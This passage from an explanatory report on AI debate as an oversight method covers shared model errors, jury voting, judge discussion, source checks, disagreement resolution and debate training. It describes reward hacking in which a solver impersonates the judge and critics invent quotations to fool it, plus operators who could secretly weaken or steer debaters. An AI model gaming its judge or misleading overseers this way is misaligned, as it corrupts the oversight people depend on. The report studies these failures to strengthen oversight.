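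The researchers also asked each model beforehand for its own position, repeatedly and in different words, and kept only questions that all four answered consistently. Every model was more persuasive when it argued for the position it had given. Carro and colleagues take this as evidence that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

Another explanation is that the judge agreed with the debaters' beliefs. If Claude 3.5 Haiku also thinks that trainers shouldn't lie about their qualifications, the debater arguing against lying will win more often without arguing any better. The researchers did not measure the judge's own positions, so the experiment can't separate these explanations.

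Reading the messages one at a time might not reveal the imbalance. When another AI model compared individual arguments outside the debates, it rated those that went against a debater's belief as clearer, more relevant and better supported. Different models judged the debates and the individual arguments, which may explain some of the contrast. Even so, an auditor who finds both sides' messages equally well written shouldn't conclude that the sides are evenly matched.

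Letting the agents choose their own sides doesn't guarantee that they will disagree either. When the researchers described a judge whose outlook conflicted with a model's position, the model often chose to defend the judge's view. If both agents adopt the judge's view, they could easily choose the same answer.

When the debaters took turns, the second speaker won significantly more than half of the 290 debates for five of the six pairs of models. The second speaker could answer the first in every round and had the last word. Liu and colleagues found a hint, using detective stories, that people may instead favour the first speaker.

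All of these results depend on one AI judge that could not answer "neither" or "I don't know". The questions had no right answers, so the experiment can't show whether belief or speaking order made verdicts less accurate. Human judges may not share the AI judge's preferences, since people responded to debate differently from weaker AI models in the 2026 experiments by Carro and colleagues.

### Two debaters built from the same model

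Using two copies of one model is a simple way to give both sides equal skill. But the copies start with the same beliefs, so one of them has to argue against what it believes. If models argue better for their own beliefs, the other copy has an advantage, which helps the judge when the model is right but misleads the judge when it is wrong.

The copies also share gaps in their knowledge. In the boiler debate, suppose the government has just ended a grant for heat pumps, but the model's information predates the change. The agent arguing for the heat pump relies on the grant. Its opponent could win by pointing out that the grant has ended, but it has the same outdated information, so it argues only about the grant's size.

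Using a different model helps somewhat. *Hidden Clones* (2026) compared 17 models that answer questions about images. The correlation between two models' errors was 0.67 on average when they came from the same family and 0.53 when they came from different families. A correlation of 1 means that two models with the same error rate fail on exactly the same questions. If each model gets 20% of questions wrong and the correlation is r, then

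share of questions both get wrong = 0.2² + r × 0.2 × 0.8

| Two models, each wrong 20% of the time | Both wrong |
|---|---|
| Identical errors | 20% |
| Same family (r = 0.67) | 15% |
| Different families (r = 0.53) | 12% |
| Independent errors (r = 0) | 4% |

At these rates, an opponent from another family would still be wrong on more than half of the questions the first model gets wrong.

Studies of text models also find many shared errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini have an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), more accurate models tend to make more similar errors, so using better models may not solve the problem of shared errors.

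In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. But on 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right. So there may be an opponent that would get the answer right, but the organiser can't tell in advance which model it is.

Using models from different developers does not ensure that they make different mistakes. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) tested the prediction that a checking model from another family would share fewer errors with the model it checked, and found that it did not. The checking model seemed to contribute most when its errors differed most from the first model's, although the study compared only six arrangements. An organiser should therefore compare the two models' mistakes on questions with known answers before pairing them.

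Assigning opposite sides keeps copies of the same model from coming to agree, as they otherwise may. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, let five copies of GPT-4o answer questions without assigned sides. Of the answers that stayed the same when the copies reconsidered alone, 29.3% changed to match another copy's answer once the copies saw each other's positions. Some of these changes were corrections and others were new errors. Even with an assigned side, though, a debater can't bring up a fact it doesn't know.

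These studies show that models share errors when they answer questions, but they don't measure how often two debaters both leave the same error unmentioned in front of a human judge. The rate could be lower than the correlations suggest, because a debater defending an unlikely answer may look for evidence the model would otherwise have ignored. Giving the debaters up-to-date sources could also help, if they check them.

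### Checks that a user or auditor can make

An auditor can separate the strength of an answer from the strength of its debater by having the agents swap sides and speaking order. With two agents, M and N, and two answers, X and Y, this takes four debates. The table shows which answer would win each debate if only one factor affected the verdict.

| Debate | X has the better case | M is the stronger debater | Speaking second helps |
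|---|---|---|---|
| M argues for X and speaks first | X | X | Y |
| M argues for X and speaks second | X | X | X |
| M argues for Y and speaks first | X | Y | X |
| M argues for Y and speaks second | X | Y | Y |

Each version of a debate needs its own group of judges, because anyone who has read one version already knows the arguments. A person using the system alone can at least run a swapped version after deciding and see whether it changes their mind.

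Swapping doesn't catch an operator who weakens whichever agent argues for a particular answer. If the heating company weakens whichever agent argues for repair, repair will lose all four debates, just as it would if it really had the worse case. To check for this, the user can ask an AI system that the company doesn't control for the strongest case for repair. If that system raises an important, true point that the debate left out, the agent arguing for repair was too weak or shared a blind spot with its opponent. An auditor can also put the outside system into the debate, on each side in turn because it may be a stronger or weaker debater overall.

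Neither of these checks helps if both answers are wrong, so the judge should be able to answer "neither" and should ask before the debate which other answers the operator considered. In the experiments with known answers, a right answer was always available, so they don't show whether people would reject both sides when they should. An auditor could find out by including some questions where both answers are wrong and counting how often judges choose "neither". The auditor should also count this on ordinary questions, to see whether judges reject right answers too.

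The operator should also say who controls the agents, what that party stands to gain, who chose the question and answers, and how many debates were run before the one shown. Lee and Lee suggest showing whether agents share memory or sources, and recording why an agent changed its position. Because specific disclosures seem to protect people better than general ones, the operator should publish both debaters' full instructions side by side. A user could then see, for example, whether only one was told to keep its answers short.

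## Adding safeguards: evidence checks, several judges and other formats

Even when two debaters are evenly matched and really opposed, a judge may overlook evidence or make the same mistake every time. An organiser can add judges, help each judge check the evidence, or change the agents' goals. Researchers have tested some of these safeguards on people and others only on AI judges.

| Safeguard | Who took part in the tests |
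|---|---|
| Voting by several judges | People, in a reanalysis of individual verdicts, and AI judges |
| Discussion among judges | People and AI judges |
| Checklists and written reasons | Nobody (researchers tested courtroom judges' reasoning, but not these remedies) |
| Access to sources, and visible inconsistencies | People using a single AI system, not judging a debate |
| Agents that try to resolve their disagreement | AI judges only |
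| Training debaters against a judge | AI judges only |

### What a majority vote can fix

An organiser can show the same debate to several people, have each decide alone, and take the majority's answer. Suppose there are three judges, each is right with probability p, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right if all three are right or if exactly two are:

chance that the majority is right = p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

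If three judges vote independently and each is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 65% of the time (0.216 + 0.432). If each is right 40% of the time, the majority is right only about 35% of the time (0.064 + 0.288). Larger juries magnify both effects.

| Each judge is right | Majority of 3 | Majority of 9 | Majority of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of the time | 65% | 73% | 85% |
| 50% of the time | 50% | 50% | 50% |
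| 40% of the time | 35% | 27% | 15% |

The first row illustrates the Condorcet jury theorem. As *The doctrinal paradox* (2018) states it, the majority's chance of being right rises towards 100% as the jury grows, provided that jurors act independently and each is more likely than not to be right.

People's mistakes are rarely independent, because the same questions mislead many of them. Suppose each judge is right 60% of the time overall. On ordinary questions, which make up 60% of the total, each judge is right 80% of the time. On the other 40%, a common misconception lowers that to 30%.

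| Questions | One judge | Majority of 3 | Majority of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80% | 90% | Nearly 100% |
| Misleading | 30% | 22% | 2% |
| All | 60% | 62% | 61% |

The largest jury gets nearly all the ordinary questions right and nearly all the misleading ones wrong, so it is hardly more accurate overall than one person. Judge hacking would make this worse, because a debater that could steer every argument towards a misleading point would beat 25 judges more often than it would beat one. Voudouris (2026), in *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, proposes using juries to judge AI debates, but warns that they help only when jurors' errors are relatively uncorrelated and that voting can amplify biases they share. Recruiting jurors with different training and different beliefs about the subject should therefore matter more than recruiting many similar ones.

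*SLMJury* (2026) gives a formula for the effect of shared errors. If K judges each have an error rate of ε, and the average correlation between their errors is ρ, the share of judges who are wrong has a variance of

ε(1 − ε) × [1 + (K − 1)ρ] / K

By this measure, K judges are equivalent to only K / [1 + (K − 1)ρ] independent ones. With a correlation (ρ) of 0.5, three judges are equivalent to 1.5 independent judges and nine to 1.8, and the total stays below two however many are added. *SLMJury* tested small AI models as judges of whether answers were correct. The best three-model jury was right 89.61% of the time, compared with 89.55% for the best single model, and cost three times as much to run.

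Voting helped people more in a fact-checking experiment by Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*. Their 475 participants checked sentences written by an AI system, without any debate. Individual ratings were right 75.1% of the time, and a majority vote, with an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence, was right 80.6% of the time. A majority vote of five equally accurate judges would have been right about 90% of the time if their mistakes were independent. Ties explain some of the shortfall, because the researchers counted them as "inaccurate", but the main reason is probably that participants tended to make the same mistakes.

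### Groups of people judging AI debates

Carro and colleagues reanalysed human verdicts on AI debates to see how groups would have voted. They took 216 people who had judged debates alone in three of their experiments and sorted them into 72 artificial groups of three, so that everyone in a group had read a debate on the same question. They then calculated each group's vote before and after the debate, both with equal votes and with more weight for more confident judges.

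| Voting rule | Groups right before the debate | Groups right after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Equal votes | 43.1% (31 of 72) | 62.5% (45 of 72) |
| Votes weighted by confidence | 45.8% (33 of 72) | 65.3% (47 of 72) |

Both gains were significant (p = 0.028) and larger than the 16-point gain among people who judged alone. But they measure how much groups improved after a debate, so they don't show whether a group does better than one judge. Counted individually, the same 216 people improved by 13 points. When judges are right about half the time, a vote among three magnifies any change in their accuracy by about one and a half times, so 13 points becomes 19 or 20. For example, if individual accuracy rose from 47% to 60%, the majority's accuracy would rise from 46% to 65%. The gain is larger partly because voting made the groups slightly less accurate before the debate.

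Comparing groups with individuals after the debate is more useful. Across the three experiments that supplied the judges, 190 of 324 people (59%) were right at that point, so voting added about four percentage points. The formula predicts a gain of this size for independent judges, but with only 72 groups the gain could also be due to chance. Weighting votes by confidence gave the right answer in only two more groups than equal voting, too few to show that it works better.

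Groups of judges were less accurate when most members held a false general belief about the topic. Debate raised the accuracy of these groups' majority answers from 19.4% to 41.7%. In the other half of the groups, where most members held the true belief, the majority answer was right 83.3% of the time after the debate.

### Letting the judges talk

A jury discusses the case before it decides. Carro and colleagues tested this kind of discussion with 127 people who had each read a debate and given a verdict. The participants then joined small online group chats, where a neutral coordinator encouraged everyone to take part and ended the discussion after three to ten minutes.

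Accuracy barely changed, from 63.0% before discussion to 62.2% after. Six people switched from a wrong answer to the right one, and seven did the reverse. Average confidence still rose from 66 to 71 out of 100. Another 105 people each talked with two AI models, one assigned to each answer. Their accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which was not a significant change, and their confidence rose from 71 to 76.

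Discussion may work better in other settings. Carro and colleagues cite an experiment by Navajas and colleagues in which one minute of discussion in small groups improved collective accuracy. But there is no evidence yet that discussion is worth the extra time in AI debates. It would be safer to collect everybody's verdict before they talk, so that the organiser can still count the independent votes.

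Discussion among AI judges can go wrong. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority changed their answers 25% of the time, compared with 8% for those in the majority. When the panel had to agree, minority judges changed their answers 54% of the time and majority judges 5%, and the group's accuracy fell from 49% to 44%. In panels that did not have to agree, minority judges were also more likely to abandon a right answer than to adopt one. In panels of seven judges built from different models, discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64%. These judges were also assigned different personas, so the improvement may not have come from the mix of models. Expanding panels from three judges to seven did not significantly improve accuracy under any of the rules.

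### Making the judge slow down

A single judge may decide better by working through the evidence methodically than by following a first impression. Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2007), in *Blinking on the Bench*, argue that courtroom judges generally decide by intuition and only sometimes override it with deliberation. They gave trial judges the Cognitive Reflection Test, three short problems that each have a tempting wrong answer. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs five. According to the ABA Journal, a magazine for American lawyers, 15% of the judges got all three problems right and 31% got all three wrong.

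Guthrie and colleagues suggest giving judges more time, having them write opinions, training them with feedback, and using scripts, checklists and tests that list the factors to consider. A training document from the Tennessee Courts also recommends checklists and feedback, and notes that checklists have improved doctors' and pilots' performance. These proposals are reasonable. However, the experiments on courtroom judges show only that intuition can mislead them, and don't establish that checklists prevent this.

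A checklist for the judge of an AI debate could address the mistakes that judges made in earlier experiments:

- Which disputed point would change the answer?
- What evidence did each side give on that point, and has anyone checked it?
- Did the other side reply to that evidence?
- Would the verdict be the same if the two sides had swapped writing styles?

Answering these questions in writing might add a few minutes to each verdict, and nobody knows whether it would make the verdicts better. An organiser could test this by giving the checklist to a random half of the judges and comparing the two groups' accuracy and side shift. If a fixed checklist were used in training, debaters might learn to write whatever makes a judge tick the boxes.

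### Sources and visible inconsistencies

The evidence for giving people sources is better, although it comes from people using a single AI system. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked 308 people difficult factual questions and showed them answers from a fictional AI system called Theta. They varied whether the answer was right, whether it came with an explanation, and whether it came with links to sources.

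| What came with the answer | Reliance on right answers | Reliance on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| An explanation | Rose | Rose |
| Sources | Rose, but less than with an explanation | Fell |

People also relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself than when it was consistent or when there was no explanation. For example, an inconsistent explanation might say that Paris has hosted the Summer Olympics three times and Tokyo twice, then conclude that Tokyo has hosted them more often.

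This is encouraging for debate, because an opponent has a reason to point out inconsistencies that a reader might miss. But Kim and colleagues did not test whether pointing them out helps. They also used inconsistencies that occurred naturally in AI answers instead of adding them at random, so the inconsistent answers may have differed from the consistent ones in other ways.

Jain and colleagues tested what kind of help people need when an AI system is unsure. Their AI fact-checker searched the web and rated each of 1,918 sentences up to 50 times, and its confidence was the share of ratings that agreed. It judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, it was right 60.5% of the time, while the majority verdict of human raters was right 71.3% of the time. Using the human verdicts for those sentences and the AI verdicts for the rest raised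 overall accuracy to 89.3%.

The researchers then tried ten ways of helping people with the doubtful sentences. Showing the AI system's verdict, explanation and confidence made people rely on it too much. Showing only its search results and selected quotations helped when the system was right and did no harm when it was wrong. With this help, overall accuracy reached 91.3%, which implies that people were right about roughly 85% of the doubtful sentences.

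This is a strong alternative to debate for questions that people can research, because it needs no opponent and requires human attention in only 15% of cases. It also avoids the usual trade-off between over-reliance and useful reliance. But the benefit disappeared as raters gained practice, and the more leading kinds of help became harmful. An organiser who uses the same judges repeatedly should test from time to time whether the help still works.

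### When a few checks can mislead

Being able to check a few claims may leave a judge worse off than being able to check none. Suppose the judge in the necklace mystery may ask one question about the story. Barrow's accuser says Barrow wore a suit with large pockets. The judge asks about the suit, learns that this is true, and trusts the accuser more. But both sides already agreed about the pockets, and the useful question was whether Barrow could reach his coat.

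A judge who takes one successful check as proof of honesty will be badly overconfident, because a debater with a false answer can still say mostly true things. Suppose 95% of a debater's claims are true when it defends the right answer and 80% are true when it defends the wrong one. If an undecided judge checks one random claim and finds it true, the chance that this debater is right rises only from 50% to 54% (0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80)).

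Finding a false claim is much more informative. In the same example, it lowers the chance that the debater is right from 50% to 20%. But if the checker also rejects one true claim in ten, a failed check lowers the chance only to 34%. A checker could easily reject true claims if it treats "the story doesn't mention this" as "this is false". Duncan's accuser might say that Barrow's coat stayed in the closet all evening, when the story says only that the hostess hung it there. A strict checker would reject the claim, and the judge might then ignore the best evidence that Barrow is innocent.

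An organiser can reduce these risks by checking the point the answers depend on, and by reporting "supported", "contradicted" and "not mentioned" as separate results. Marking every quotation automatically, as in the reading-comprehension debates, also means the judge doesn't have to choose what to check. The researchers marked quotations in all of those debates, so the results don't show how much the marking contributed.

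### Agents that look for the point they differ on

In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) replace the contest with an attempt to reach agreement. Each agent first gives its own answer. If the answers differ, the agents look for the crux, the premise or reasoning step that explains why they disagree. They discuss it for up to five turns, and on each turn an agent may keep its answer or adopt the other's. The judge then reads the discussion and decides.

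The researchers tested this on 620 expert-level questions on which the two agents had initially disagreed and one was right. The judges were two weak AI models. For comparison, the judges also answered alone, after reading an ordinary debate, or after reading a case from each agent, written without responding to the other.

| What the judge had to go on | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as agents | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 as agents | Average |
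|---|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 19.2% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| A debate | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
| Two separate cases | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |

Disagreement resolution beat debate by 13 percentage points on average, though most of this gap came from the second pair of agents. The debate result is very poor, since a judge who picked one of the two agents' answers at random would have been right half the time. Two separate cases also beat debate, so these judges seem to have had trouble following the exchange. For the first pair of agents, two separate cases beat disagreement resolution as well.

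The first answer of the more accurate agent in each pair was right 64.6% of the time, slightly more often than disagreement resolution. Someone who already knows which agent is more reliable on such questions may therefore gain nothing from the discussion. But the second pair was right more often together (67.6%) than its better member was alone (64.9%), so discussion can sometimes help.

The judge had little influence on these results. The agents agreed in about 98% of cases, and GPT-4o-mini, one of the judges, accepted their agreed answer 605 of 607 times. Its accuracy therefore depended almost entirely on whether the agents had settled on the right answer. When both settle on a wrong one, which Jiang and colleagues call an agreement trap, neither agent points out the mistake to the judge. GPT-4o was especially changeable as an agent. Half of its recorded moves were from a wrong answer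 to the right one, but 36% went from right to wrong.

The advantage over debate also disappeared with stronger judges. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as the agents, disagreement resolution was 6.3 points better than debate for the weakest judges but about three points worse for stronger ones.

The study had no human judges, so it is unclear which group people would resemble. They might question an agreed answer more than GPT-4o-mini did, or find agreement between two experts even more reassuring. The researchers also assumed that the agents were generally reliable and followed their instructions. If an operator told one agent to give in, the judge would see a friendly discussion that ended in agreement. An organiser who doesn't trust the agents may do better to keep them on opposite sides and ask both to name the crux before the judge decides. This would keep the most useful part of the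 method without allowing a false agreement, but it still needs testing.

### Training debaters against a judge

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* tests debate as a training method on hard math problems. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge supplies the reward. Reward hacking means earning a high reward without doing the task well, and judge hacking is one form of it.

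One model played two roles. As the solver, it wrote a solution, and as the critic, it argued that the solution was wrong. A weaker model acted as the judge and gave eight independent verdicts. If six favoured the solver, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. In a comparison run, the judge saw the solution without criticism. The researchers knew the right answers but used them only to measure accuracy, except in a third run that rewarded right answers directly.

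| Source of the reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| AI judge, no critic | 72.6% |
| AI judge, with a critic | 74.7% |
| The known right answers | 77.3% |

The critic closed 45% of the accuracy gap between training with an AI judge alone and training with the right answers. This was a small gain of two percentage points, but the critic also kept accuracy near its peak instead of letting it decline. The steadier accuracy matters more in practice, because developers who don't know the right answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop. Without a critic, the solver was impersonating the judge or a critic in about 90% of its solutions by the time training was 30% complete.

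The critic also needed a length limit. Without one, it wrote more and more and won almost every exchange, because the judge favoured longer criticism. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but the researchers warn that such limits may also prevent a critic from explaining a subtle error. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic routinely invented quotations from the solution, and the judge often believed them. An automatic quotation check might have caught them.

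The researchers told some critics to be fair by confirming correct solutions and criticising only important flaws. The reward for winning outweighed this instruction, and these critics ended up as combative as those told to make the strongest case against the solution. Reward also outweighed the researchers' instruction to the solver to give wrong answers, this time with a better result. The solver gave wrong answers at first, but learned to solve the problems correctly because that earned more reward.

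Training with a critic is slower and more complicated. The researchers had to cut each learning step to a quarter of its size to keep training stable, and only half of each batch trained the solver. Extra turns helped only with the weakened judge. In early experiments with the standard judge, letting the solver answer the critic had no advantage.

No human judged the solutions during training, and the experiment did not test whether people judge more accurately when they hear from models trained this way. Mathematics problems also have definite answers, which the judge could sometimes work out independently. On a question about values or an uncertain forecast, it may be much harder to tell whether a critic's objection is sound or merely persuasive.
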